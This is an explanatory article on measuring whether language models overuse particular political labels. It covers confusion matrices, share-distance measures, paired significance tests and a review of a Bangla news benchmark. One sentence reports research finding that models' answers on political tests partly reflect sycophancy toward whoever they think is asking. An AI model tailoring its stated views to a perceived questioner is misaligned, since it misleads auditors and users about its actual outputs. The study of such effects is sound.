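# Measuring Whether Language Models Favour Particular Political Labels

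## Political labels, reference labels and three meanings of bias

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. Among many other tasks, people now use these models for political sorting, in which the model reads an article, a post or a description of a person and answers with a category such as "left" or "right". Researchers then compare its answers with categories that they treat as correct. Papers often call a model politically biased when it uses one category much more often than it should. That may be right, but "biased" can mean several things, and the overuse can have more than one cause.

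In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023 (version gpt-3.5-turbo-0613), to label news articles as left, right, center or uncertain. "Center" meant that the article had no obvious leaning, and "uncertain" meant that the model could not determine one. Each article already had a label derived from human judgement, which the model did not see. This is the reference label, the category that researchers treat as correct, and most papers call it the "ground truth". A model has a label tendency if it uses a category more or less often than that category appears among the reference labels, whatever the cause.

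### Who uses the labels

Social scientists are the main users. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models and found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 did not address validating the model. Researchers were also careless about classifier errors before language models. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used earlier text classifiers and found that 85% reported some measure of the classifier's accuracy, but only 19% said outright that it had misclassified texts.

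Language models can label far more text than human raters can. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) estimated the slant of 408,464 American news episodes from 2013 to 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), then trained a neural network on those scores to cover the whole collection. Over 90% of Fox News episodes were classed as clearly partisan, against about 55% for MSNBC and 30% for CNN. But a labeller that tended to call liberal talk neutral could produce the same gap from equally partisan stations. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated their main findings on a random subset with four other models of differing political leanings, and checked the scores against trained human raters. The repetition makes it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o explains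 the results. It cannot rule out a tendency that all five models share, so the evidence against that has to come from the human ratings.

Media monitors, which track the slant of news outlets for the public, work in a similar way. Ad Fontes Media, an American ratings company, now adds daily AI scores to its human analysts' ratings. In *Media Bias Detector*, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) describe a website where GPT-4o sorts articles from ten publishers into five grades from Democrat to Republican. They report that the model tends to link climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of what the article argues. A newspaper with a large crime desk could therefore be rated more Republican than its articles are.

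Labelling errors that lean in one direction can reverse a finding. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as favor, against or none. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against, compared with 27.9% in Zephyr-7B's labels and 43.9% in both Mistral-7B's and Qwen2.5-7B's. Anyone who relied on Zephyr's labels would report that a minority of the tweets expressed opposition, when about two-thirds did. Larger models reduce this risk but don't remove it. Baumann and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to relabel the data for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the most capable models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and these errors were more often missed effects than false positives.

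### Label sets and reference labels

The most familiar political labels are left, centre and right, which are sometimes divided into finer steps. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate news outlets on a seven-point scale from far-left to far-right, from only their web addresses.

Where politics does not line up on one left–right axis, researchers often label text by its stance toward the government. *Read Between the Lines* (Lia, Dipta and colleagues, 2025) sorts Bangladeshi news into government-leaning, neutral and government-critical. An excess of "government-leaning" labels does not indicate a lean to the left or right, and its political meaning changes whenever the government does. Support-or-oppose labels, like Kotte's, apply to a single issue or actor. Party names are the most direct choice. *You Are What You Read* (Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues, 2026) describes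 a collection of 1,329 Telugu-language articles from India that annotators marked as biased toward one of five parties or toward none, and a Hindi collection whose articles are labelled as for the ruling party, neutral or against it.

The middle label is suspect in all of these sets because it often covers different things. In the instructions that *The explanation makes sense* (2026) gave to models, "center" included both news that takes a neutral stance and news that balances left and right viewpoints. An angry article that quotes both camps at equal length would get the same label as a dry report of a budget vote. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, warn that categories defined mainly by what they exclude are easily overused or underused unless the instructions specify exactly when they apply.

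Reference labels come from four main sources:

- **Ratings of outlets.** An article takes the label of the outlet that published it. AllSides' *How Biased is Bing News?* (2026) counts this way: of 177 articles on Bing News, 72% came from outlets that the company rates on the left and 5% from outlets that it rates on the right.
- **Human annotation of articles.** People read each text and choose a label; Ad Fontes Media uses at least three analysts per article, one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right.
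- **Recorded votes.** *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares a model's predicted votes with those that parliaments recorded.
- **Survey answers.** Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, compare models with respondents to a survey of 60,000 American voters, and also with legislators and judges.

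All four can be disputed, and a model can only be as wrong as its reference labels are right.

### Scoring a labeller

In this invented example, a model labels 100 articles, of which 40 have the reference label left, 30 have centre and 30 have right. The table below is a confusion matrix. Its rows group the articles by reference label, and its columns group them by the label the model gave.

| Reference label | Model: left | Model: centre | Model: right | Total |
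|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 22 | 16 | 2 | 40 |
| Centre | 3 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
| Right | 1 | 8 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 26 | 48 | 26 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 22 + 24 + 21 = 67, so accuracy is 67%.

Precision is the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct. The model used "left" 26 times and was right 22 times, so its precision is 22/26, or 0.85. Recall is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. The model found 22 of the 40 left articles, so its recall is 0.55. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers than their ordinary average is, so a model that uses a label only in obvious cases cannot get a high F1.

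| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision minus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 | +0.30 |
| Centre | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.30 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.11 |

Tai and Li use the last column as a warning sign. A positive number means that the model uses the label too rarely, and a negative number means that it uses the label too often. Precision is the number of correct uses divided by the model's total for that label, while recall is the same number divided by the reference total. Precision is therefore higher than recall exactly when the model's total is smaller than the reference total. In one of their tests, Llama-3.3-70B sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan. For government attacks on civilians, its precision was 0.85 and its recall was 0.46, so it used the label only a little over half as often as the human coders did.

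Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for lucky agreement. In the invented example "left" makes up 40% of the reference labels and 26% of the model's. Two labellers who kept to those shares but assigned labels at random would both choose "left" for 0.40 × 0.26, or 10.4%, of the articles. Centre adds 14.4% and right adds 7.8%, for an expected agreement of 32.6%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the model covers:

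(0.67 − 0.326) / (1 − 0.326) = 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers also use kappa to compare human annotators with each other. Lia and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 73.5% of articles, with a kappa of 0.574. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 38% of articles.

Accuracy and kappa don't measure the direction of errors. Two models can both be 67% accurate when one mislabels right-wing articles as left and the other does the reverse. Totals can also mislead, because opposite errors cancel. When Kotte used Zephyr-7B to detect hate speech, the model flagged 43.0% of tweets, exactly the reference share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. Finding such errors requires the full table of model labels against reference labels, or an equivalent.

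### Three things called political bias

The model in the invented example calls 48 articles centrist when only 30 are. This looks like bias in the statistical sense, a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth. Chance can also produce a gap in any one sample, but bias does not shrink as the sample grows. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) makes the point that counts built from a classifier's output can stay wrong however many items it processes, even when its accuracy is high.

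Such a gap can also arise when the model has no preference among the labels. If a collection is 80% left and 20% right, and a model mislabels one article in ten on each side, it will label 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 74%, of the articles as left. The model appears to avoid the label "left", even though its error rate is the same for both sides.

Political scientists object to the word "bias" for a different reason. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that "political bias" usually means a departure from neutrality, and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. They write about political preferences and ideology instead, and place models on a scale alongside real politicians and voters. Wang and colleagues doubt that even the statistical sense of bias fits news, since an article generally has no true slant on record, and they prefer to compare publishers with one another. Part of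 this objection does not apply to a label tendency, because it is measured against a definite set of reference labels, but those labels are not necessarily neutral.

A label tendency also differs from the opinions a model states when asked. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, had models agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, then compared the answers with those of the political parties. They reserve "bias" for a reliable preference on a particular policy and "worldview" for a pattern that holds across policies. The larger models in their test, Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5, agreed more with left-leaning parties overall but also favoured law and order, and had no consistent preference on migration. Other researchers use political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place a respondent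 on political scales. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models' answers to these tests partly reflect who the model thinks is asking.

Bias can also mean slant in the text a model writes. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles to summarise and measured the leaning of the summaries. Google's Gemma-3 27B produced 65.6% right-leaning content, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models produced between 44% and 54% left-leaning content. Most of the models over-represented the right, whereas studies usually find that chatbots state left-of-centre opinions. These findings may not conflict, because the two kinds of study use different models and any measurement of slant needs its own way of deciding which texts lean where. That choice can change the result a great deal. When Lin and colleagues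 had GPT-3.5 continue news articles and then label its own continuations, it called about 70% of them centrist. When the same kind of text was matched against reference articles, around 15% was classed as centrist.

A label tendency can therefore affect a measurement of slant, but it may not reflect the model's politics. The invented model calls 40% of left articles centrist but only 27% of right ones. Lin and colleagues found an imbalance in the same direction and interpreted it as a left-leaning viewpoint, presumably because a model that shares left-wing positions would tend to classify them as centrist. They state their assumption that the errors come from political bias in the model and not from a general inability to judge articles. Their data also suggest another explanation. The slanted sentences in the left-leaning articles they examined tended to come late in the text, so a model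 that gives more weight to the opening would miss more left-wing slant even if it had no political bias. Tai and Li add two other possible causes, unclear instructions and mistaken reference labels. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, test the connection between labels and politics directly by comparing how nine models label news with how they summarise it. The question for all of this research is when, if ever, a label tendency reveals anything about the opinions a model states or the slant of what it writes.

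## How predicted shares are compared with true shares

The true share of a label k, written p_k, is the fraction of articles whose reference label is k. The predicted share, q_k, is the fraction to which the model gives that label. In the invented example of 100 articles, the true shares of left, centre and right are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the predicted shares are 26%, 48% and 26%. The gaps q_k − p_k are −14, +18 and −4 percentage points. The gaps always add to zero, so a model cannot overuse one label without underusing another. "The model favours the centre" and "the model avoids the left" may therefore describe the same numbers. In a radar plot, the true and predicted shares appear as two polygons.

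Computer scientists call estimating such shares quantification. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2018) explains why a classifier that labels single items well can still estimate shares poorly. A label's misses and false uses both lower accuracy, but they offset each other in the predicted share, so only the difference between them affects it. The invented model missed 18 left articles and wrongly used "left" 4 times, so it made 22 errors, but its count of left articles is only 14 too low.

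### Recovering the shares from a results table

Many papers publish precision and recall for each label but not the predicted shares. A reader can work them out. Both scores start from the number of correct uses. For n articles, precision divides it by the model's total, n × q_k, and recall divides it by the reference total, n × p_k. Dividing recall by precision therefore leaves

q_k / p_k = recall_k / precision_k

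The results that Lia and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B, on 200 Bangladeshi news articles, can serve as a test.

| Label | True number | Precision | Recall | Recall / precision | Recovered number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-critical | 95 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 112 |
| Neutral | 72 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 45 |
| Government-leaning | 33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 44 |

The recovered numbers add up to 201 instead of 200 because the published figures are rounded. A much larger mismatch would suggest that the model left some articles unlabelled, or that the published scores are averages over several runs. The ratio is more informative than Tai and Li's difference between precision and recall. A label with precision 0.90 and recall 0.80 has the same difference as one with 0.30 and 0.20, but the model uses the first label 89% as often as it should and the second only 67%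 as often.

The formula fails when precision and recall are both zero, as they are for Qwen2.5-3B and the neutral label in Lia and colleagues' table. These zeros could mean that the model never used the label, or that it used it many times and was always wrong. Here, the ratios for the other two labels account for about 198 of the 200 articles, so the model rarely answered "neutral", if at all.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of shares

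Researchers often want one number for the whole gap. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

TV = ½ × Σ |q_k − p_k|

For the 100-article example this is ½ × (14 + 18 + 4), or 18%, which means that at least 18 of the model's answers would have to change for its shares to match the true ones. This figure can never exceed the error rate, which is 33% here. The other 15 percentage points of error cancel out in the totals.

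Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with their midpoint, m_k = (p_k + q_k) / 2:

JSD = ½ × Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ × Σ q_k log₂(q_k / m_k)

As *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes, Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same result whichever set of shares comes first, and it lies between 0 and 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. The 100-article example scores 0.027. Some software reports the square root instead, which would be 0.16 here, so a reader needs to know which version each paper uses before comparing scores.

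Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence differ mainly in how they treat rare labels. With two labels, total variation is 5% if a label's true share is 50% and the model gives it 55%. It is also 5% if the true share is 2% and the model gives it 7%, more than triple the true share. Jensen-Shannon divergence is about six times as large in the second case. Sebastiani argues that the right choice depends on the use. Relative error matters to an epidemiologist, who may announce an epidemic that doesn't exist after overestimating a very rare cause of death a hundredfold. Absolute error matters to an airline, because misjudging no-shows by five points leaves the same number of empty seats whether the true figure was 10% or 20%. For a media monitor that counts "far-right" articles, relative error probably matters more.

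Neither measure shows the direction of the gap. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the data would leave both numbers the same. Both measures also ignore the order of the labels, so moving ten articles from left to centre counts as much as moving them from left to right, provided that the true shares are equal. Sebastiani mentions one measure that accounts for order, the Earth Mover's Distance, which gives more weight to longer moves. The simplest way to show direction is to report the signed gap for each label next to the total, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* does for emotions.

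In practice, the choice of formula seldom changes which of two models looks worse. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) compared Jensen-Shannon divergence with three other measures across 15 pairs of experimental conditions, and every correlation was above 0.94. Inconsistent names cause more trouble. Sebastiani uses "absolute error" for the average of the gaps over the labels, which is 12 points in the 100-article example, while *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) uses it for the sum of the gaps, which is 36.

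### Two models with equal accuracy

The most serious omission is that shares don't show which articles the model got wrong. Suppose two more invented models each label the same 300 articles, of which 100 are left, 100 centre and 100 right. Model B labels 40 left articles as right and 40 right articles as left. Model C labels 60 left articles and 20 right articles as centre.

| Reference label | B: left | B: centre | B: right | C: left | C: centre | C: right |
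|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Right | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Predicted share | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13% | 60% | 27% |

Both models label 220 articles correctly, so both are 73% accurate. Model B's predicted shares match the true shares exactly, so any measure of the distance between them is zero. Model C's total variation distance is 27%, as large as its error rate, because none of its errors cancel. Comparing shares therefore favours B, even though B labels 40% of the left and right articles as belonging to the opposite side and C never does. C would be the better choice for someone who wanted to show readers articles from the opposing side.

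Shares therefore cannot replace the full confusion matrix. A partial remedy is to measure how much accuracy varies between labels. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) divides the standard deviation of the per-label accuracies by the overall accuracy. The result is 0.26 for Model B and 0.34 for Model C, so B's problem is at least visible.

Even precision and recall for every label do not quite determine a three-label matrix. In the 100-article example, the model called two left articles right and one right article left. A different model could call no left articles right and three right articles left, and still have the same precision and recall for every label, if its other errors shifted to compensate. (It would call 18 left articles centre, 1 centre article left, 5 centre articles right and 6 right articles centre.)

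The gap between predicted and true shares also depends on the mix of articles in the collection. Suppose that Model C keeps its error rates but labels a collection that is 10% left, 10% centre and 80% right. It will label 4% of the articles left, 32% centre and 64% right. The left share is then 6 points too low and the right share 16 points too low, compared with 20 and 7 points for the balanced articles. The model's error rate is still three times as high for left articles as for right ones, but a researcher who saw only the second collection could easily conclude that it mainly misses right-wing slant.

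Strong models also have these problems. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, had models sort statements about migrants by the kind of solidarity or anti-solidarity they expressed. The best models, including GPT-5, reached F1 scores comparable to the agreement among human annotators. Yet raw model labels overstated solidarity based on shared group membership, while the most common form in the human labels was compassion for the vulnerable. Researchers can sometimes recover the true shares from the predicted ones, but only with human labels for part of the collection.

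### What errors without a preference look like

Before anyone reads politics into a gap, it helps to know what gap a model with no preference would produce. Suppose a model labels articles correctly, except that for a fraction e of them, whatever their content, it picks one of the three labels at random. Label k then gets its true share of the articles the model handled properly, plus a third of the guesses:

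q_k = (1 − e) × p_k + e/3

A third of the guesses will be correct by luck, so accuracy is (1 − e) + e/3, or 1 − 2e/3. Subtracting p_k from the first formula gives the gap:

q_k − p_k = e × (1/3 − p_k)

The model overuses any label with a true share below one third and underuses any label with a true share above one third. The effect on rare labels can be large. With e = 0.10, the model is 93% accurate, but it uses a label with a true share of 2% for 5.1% of articles, more than two and a half times its true share. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives a non-political example. A classifier searches 1,000 rooftops, of which 100 have solar panels. It finds 98 of the 100 and wrongly reports panels on 27 (3%) of the other 900, so it counts 125. It classifies about 97% of the rooftops correctly but overestimates the number with panels by a quarter.

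Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the Bangladeshi articles was 73%, which corresponds to e = 0.405 in the baseline. Random guessing at that rate would give 42% government-critical, 35% neutral and 23% government-leaning labels. The recovered shares are about 56%, 22% and 22%. Only 16.5% of the reference labels are government-leaning, so the model overuses that label, but by no more than random errors would. Lia and colleagues suggest that models are too sensitive to cues of support for the government, but this model's overuse doesn't require that explanation. The shortage of neutral labels and the surplus of critical ones do need some explanation, because random errors would have pushed the critical share down.

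A departure from the baseline is not always political, however, because a model's guesses need not spread evenly across the labels. If the model chooses label k for a fraction r_k of its guesses, then e/3 in the formula becomes e × r_k, and r_k can reflect any habit. A model that answers "centre" whenever it guesses would have a centre surplus like Model C's without favouring either side. Reif and Schwartz found such habits in tasks far from politics when they tested ten versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models were biased towards some answers even when the answers were only letters such as A and B. Showing the models eight worked examples reduced the bias but did not remove it.

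If a collection has equal numbers of each label, the baseline is simple because the expected gap is zero for every label. If the collection is unbalanced, a researcher with the full matrix can get much the same result by turning each row into percentages and averaging the rows. Reif and Schwartz do this with the probabilities a model assigns to each answer instead of its final choices. Probabilities and final choices can show very different amounts of bias. A model that always gives "yes" 55% and "no" 45% has only a slight bias in its probabilities, but it will answer "yes" every time.

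### Tests for paired labels

In a small sample, even a gap that the baseline doesn't predict could be due to chance. The usual test for comparing two percentages is wrong here because it assumes two separate groups of articles. Here, every article has both a reference label and a model label, and the two usually agree. Penn State's *Advanced Topics I*, a lesson in an online statistics course, explains that the uncertainty of the difference between paired percentages depends on how the two answers vary together.

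**One label.** McNemar's test uses only the articles on which the reference and the model disagree about the label. If the model has no tendency, misses and false uses should be equally likely, like heads and tails. With b misses and c false uses, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For "left" in the 100-article example, b = 18 and c = 4, so the statistic is 14²/22, or 8.9. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000 (p = 0.003). The test for separate groups would give p = 0.035, which understates the evidence. Penn State's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 23 points for the shortfall, so the example shows that the model underuses "left", but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

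When there are few disagreements, researchers often use an exact version of the test, based on coin-toss probabilities. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against the standard exact version because it is too cautious. They recommend either the ordinary test or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For disagreements split 18 to 4, the exact test gives p = 0.0043 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.0026.

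The Stuart-Maxwell test tests all the labels at once for any difference between predicted and true shares. It combines the gaps for all labels and accounts for the fact that an article lost by one label is gained by another. The 100-article example gives a statistic of 11.5 with two degrees of freedom (the third gap follows from the other two), so p = 0.003. *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) points out that a significant result means at least one share is off. A McNemar test for each label is then needed to show which.

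The same test can compare two runs of one model. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) used it to check whether removing usernames and links from tweets changed a model's propaganda labels, and found no significant difference (p = 0.50). This is good evidence that the totals stayed about the same, but much weaker evidence that individual tweets kept their labels, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

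**Symmetry of errors.** Bowker's test compares each type of error with its mirror image, such as left called centre with centre called left:

Σ (n_ij − n_ji)² / (n_ij + n_ji)

Here n_ij is the number of articles with reference label i that the model labelled j, and the sum runs over every pair of labels. In the 100-article example, the total is 11.5 with three degrees of freedom (p = 0.009). The left-centre pair contributes 8.9 of the total, because the model labelled 16 left articles as centre but only 3 centre articles as left.

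Symmetry is a stricter condition than equal shares. Suppose a model calls 30 left articles centre, 30 centre articles right and 30 right articles left. Every label loses 30 articles and gains 30, so the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is zero, while Bowker's is 90. Both statistics are zero for Model B, even though it makes 80 errors, because those errors are symmetric.

All three tests work on counts, so they cannot separate a preference from the effect of unequal true shares. In the earlier example, 80% of the articles are left and the model mislabels one in ten on each side, so 1,000 articles would produce 80 errors in one direction and 20 in the other. McNemar's statistic would be 36, with a p-value far below 0.001. A significant result rules out chance as the whole explanation but not the random-error baseline, which is why Lin and colleagues' Bias Tendency Index compares error rates instead.

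Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini label news articles as left, center or right, and tested whether the models' labels differed. Their test on elections counted each of the 4,232 articles four times, once per model, as if there were about 17,000 separate articles. Ignoring the fact that the models labelled the same articles usually makes a test of shares less likely to find a difference, so the clear differences they found in the models' use of labels are probably real. A pair of models without a significant difference might still differ.

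A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues' test of error direction omits left articles called center. These are rightward errors, because the model's label lies to the right of the reference label. The test counts only left or center articles called right as rightward errors, and right articles called left or center as leftward errors. Model C would then have no rightward errors and 20 leftward ones, the strongest leftward result possible. Including the missing category would give it 60 rightward errors and 20 leftward ones, so the test would reverse the finding for any model that behaved like C.

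### Intervals and repeated testing

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of a distance or of a ratio such as recall over precision, since there is no simple formula for it. They draw a new sample of the same size from the articles, with replacement, so some articles appear more than once and others not at all. Each article keeps its predicted and true labels. They compute the measure on the new sample, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty range.

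Bootstrap draws should match how the articles were collected. Lia and colleagues' 200 articles cover only 46 events, and a model that misclassifies one article about an event may well misclassify the others. Drawing whole events instead of single articles therefore gives a wider, more accurate interval. This interval does not include uncertainty about the reference labels or the effect of changing the prompt.

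Small distances need careful interpretation because a distance cannot be negative, so random errors alone can push it above zero. In a sample of 100 articles, a model that made as many errors as the invented one but favoured no label would typically have a total variation distance of 5 or 6 points. An interval of 3 to 9 points would therefore be weak evidence that a model favours particular labels, even though it excludes zero.

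Finding no significant difference does not show that the model's labels match the human ones, particularly in a small sample. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a set margin. The study replaced human annotators' labels with a model's and measured the change in Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. The model passed on film ratings but failed on statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, even though average agreement was nearly identical with and without the model's labels. Random labels failed the test on both datasets.

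Running many tests produces false positives. A benchmark like Lia and colleagues', with 28 models and three labels, allows 84 McNemar tests, and about four would fall below p = 0.05 by chance if no model had any tendency. The usual remedy is Holm's correction, which Zhang and colleagues applied when they compared pairs of models. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's published scores imply that it missed 8 government-leaning articles and wrongly used the label 19 times, which gives p = 0.03. That would be significant in a single test, but with 84 tests the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0006. The model's shortage of neutral labels, with 36 misses and 9 false uses, would still be significant after correction.

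### Refusals and uncertain answers

These calculations all assume that the model labels every article. But models sometimes refuse, or answer "uncertain" where the instructions allow it, and the predicted shares then depend on whether the researcher counts those articles in the total. Suppose a model labels the 300 balanced articles correctly, except that it answers "uncertain" for 40 of the 100 right-wing ones. If the researcher keeps "uncertain" as a fourth label, the predicted shares are 33% left, 33% centre, 20% right and 13% uncertain. If the researcher drops the uncertain answers and divides by the remaining 260, the shares become 38% left, 38% centre and 23% right. Compared with true shares of one third each, the model now seems to overuse "left", even though every article it labelled "left" was left-wing.

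A third option is to drop the same 40 articles from the reference labels too. The shares then match exactly, so the comparison no longer shows the tendency or that every unanswered article was right-wing. Recall also depends on how unanswered articles are counted. For right-wing articles, it is 60% if unanswered ones count as misses and 100% if they don't, so the ratio of recall to precision is 0.6 or 1. A results table is hard to interpret unless readers know which rule was used.

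Keeping the extra label is usually the safest choice because it loses nothing. The manual page for *symmetry* in Stata, a widely used statistics program, does this with a survey of 344 Americans who judged President Reagan's foreign policy before and after the Iran-Contra affair. It treats "unsure" as a full category, which 83 people chose before and 79 after. The tests work because people could be unsure both times. Reference labels for news articles rarely include "uncertain". When they don't, its true share is zero, and if the model uses it often, the Stuart-Maxwell test will report a difference regardless of the left and right shares. *USDC* (2024) avoids this by giving both human annotators and models the label "stance not inferrable". Humans and models agreed well on that label, but much less on the mild positions "somewhat in favor" and "somewhat against".

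Researchers also create missing answers when they discard labels that a classifier assigned with low confidence. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) handles this sensibly by judging its stance classifier on both its F1 score and the number of answers that remain after the exclusions. Zhang and colleagues instead told their models to respond only with left, center or right. This keeps the denominator fixed, but a model must then choose a label even when it is uncertain, and if it tends to choose "center", its uncertain answers will be mistaken for centrist ones.

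## Radar plots and the Bangla news benchmark

Lia and colleagues released BanglaBias, a benchmark of Bangladeshi news articles, in October 2025. The study shows its models' predicted label shares on radar plots and reports precision and recall for every label, so readers can check the plots against the numbers. Its main claim about label tendencies is that models overuse "government-leaning".

### The articles and the models

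The team chose 46 controversial events, including the Rana Plaza factory collapse, the student protests over road safety and the boycotted twelfth national election. For each event they collected one to five Bangla articles, 200 in all. BBC Bangla supplied 37 and the newspaper Prothom Alo 20, while a few came from blogs and one from a political party's website. Two annotators labelled every article, and a third settled their disagreements. This produced 95 government-critical, 72 neutral and 33 government-leaning articles.

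The 28 models, all from 2024 or 2025, fall into five groups by number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training:

| Group | Parameters | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | under 2 billion | 3 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-1.7B |
| Compact | 2 to 10 billion | 7 | Llama-3.1-8B, TigerLLM-9B |
| Standard | 10 to 40 billion | 6 | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Massive | over 40 billion | 7 | Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
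| Proprietary | undisclosed | 5 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Fifteen of the 28 models belong to the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a count of models is partly a count of Qwen versions. Each model received one article at a time and had to return a label with a short reason. The researchers then examined the scores for each label, confusion heatmaps, radar plots and the models' reasons.

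### Scores for each label

The models were best at identifying critical articles, where the highest F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.68 for neutral articles and 0.65 for government-leaning ones. Lia and colleagues suggest that critical articles contain obvious cues, such as words for fraud and negligence.

But part of the advantage comes from the true shares. A model that gives every article the same label has a recall of 1 for that label and a precision equal to the label's true share p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). This is 0.64 for critical, 0.53 for neutral and 0.28 for government-leaning. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B beats these figures by 0.19, 0.09 and 0.37. Its F1 is lowest for neutral articles and its gain there is by far the smallest, which supports the study's conclusion that neutral articles are the real difficulty. Eleven of the 28 models scored below 0.53 on the neutral label, so they would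 have done better on it by calling every article neutral.

### Confusion heatmaps

A confusion heatmap is a confusion matrix with shading for larger counts. BanglaBias has one for each size group, combining the answers of all the models in the group. Pooling makes the patterns easier to see, but one odd model can dominate them. The nano models labelled neutral articles government-leaning 140 times out of a possible 216, and 72 of those came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which labelled all 200 articles government-leaning.

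The compact models more often made a different mistake, calling neutral articles critical 189 times out of 504. The proprietary models mislabelled 120 neutral articles and called critical articles government-leaning only 25 times. These counts, with the published precision and recall, are enough to reconstruct the proprietary group's whole confusion matrix to within a few articles.

| Reference label | Called critical | Called neutral | Called government-leaning | Total |
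|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 333 (70%) | 117 (25%) | 25 (5%) | 475 |
| Neutral | 55 (15%) | 240 (67%) | 65 (18%) | 360 |
| Government-leaning | 8 (5%) | 52 (32%) | 105 (64%) | 165 |
| Total | 396 | 409 | 195 | 1,000 |

Most of the errors involved the neutral label. The five models seldom labelled criticism as support or support as criticism, and they made these two errors at about the same rate.

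### How to build and read a radar plot

A radar plot has one spoke per label, all starting from the same centre. With three labels, the spokes are 120 degrees apart. Each label's share is marked as a distance along its spoke, and straight lines join the marks. The true shares in BanglaBias form a lopsided triangle, with corners at 47.5% on the critical spoke, 36% on the neutral spoke and 16.5% on the government-leaning spoke. Lia and colleagues draw this triangle in black on each of five plots, one per model size group, and add a triangle for every model in the group.

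A model overuses a label if its corner lies further out than the black triangle's, and underuses it if its corner lies further in. GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled 52% of the articles neutral, so its triangle extends well past the black one on the neutral spoke and falls short of it on the critical spoke.

*Radar Charts*, from the US public health agency CDC, recommends radar charts for comparing the profiles of a few entities on a common scale, as long as there are not too many variables. Predicted and true shares meet these conditions. Readers can also recognise a familiar shape quickly, which helps when a page holds many small plots.

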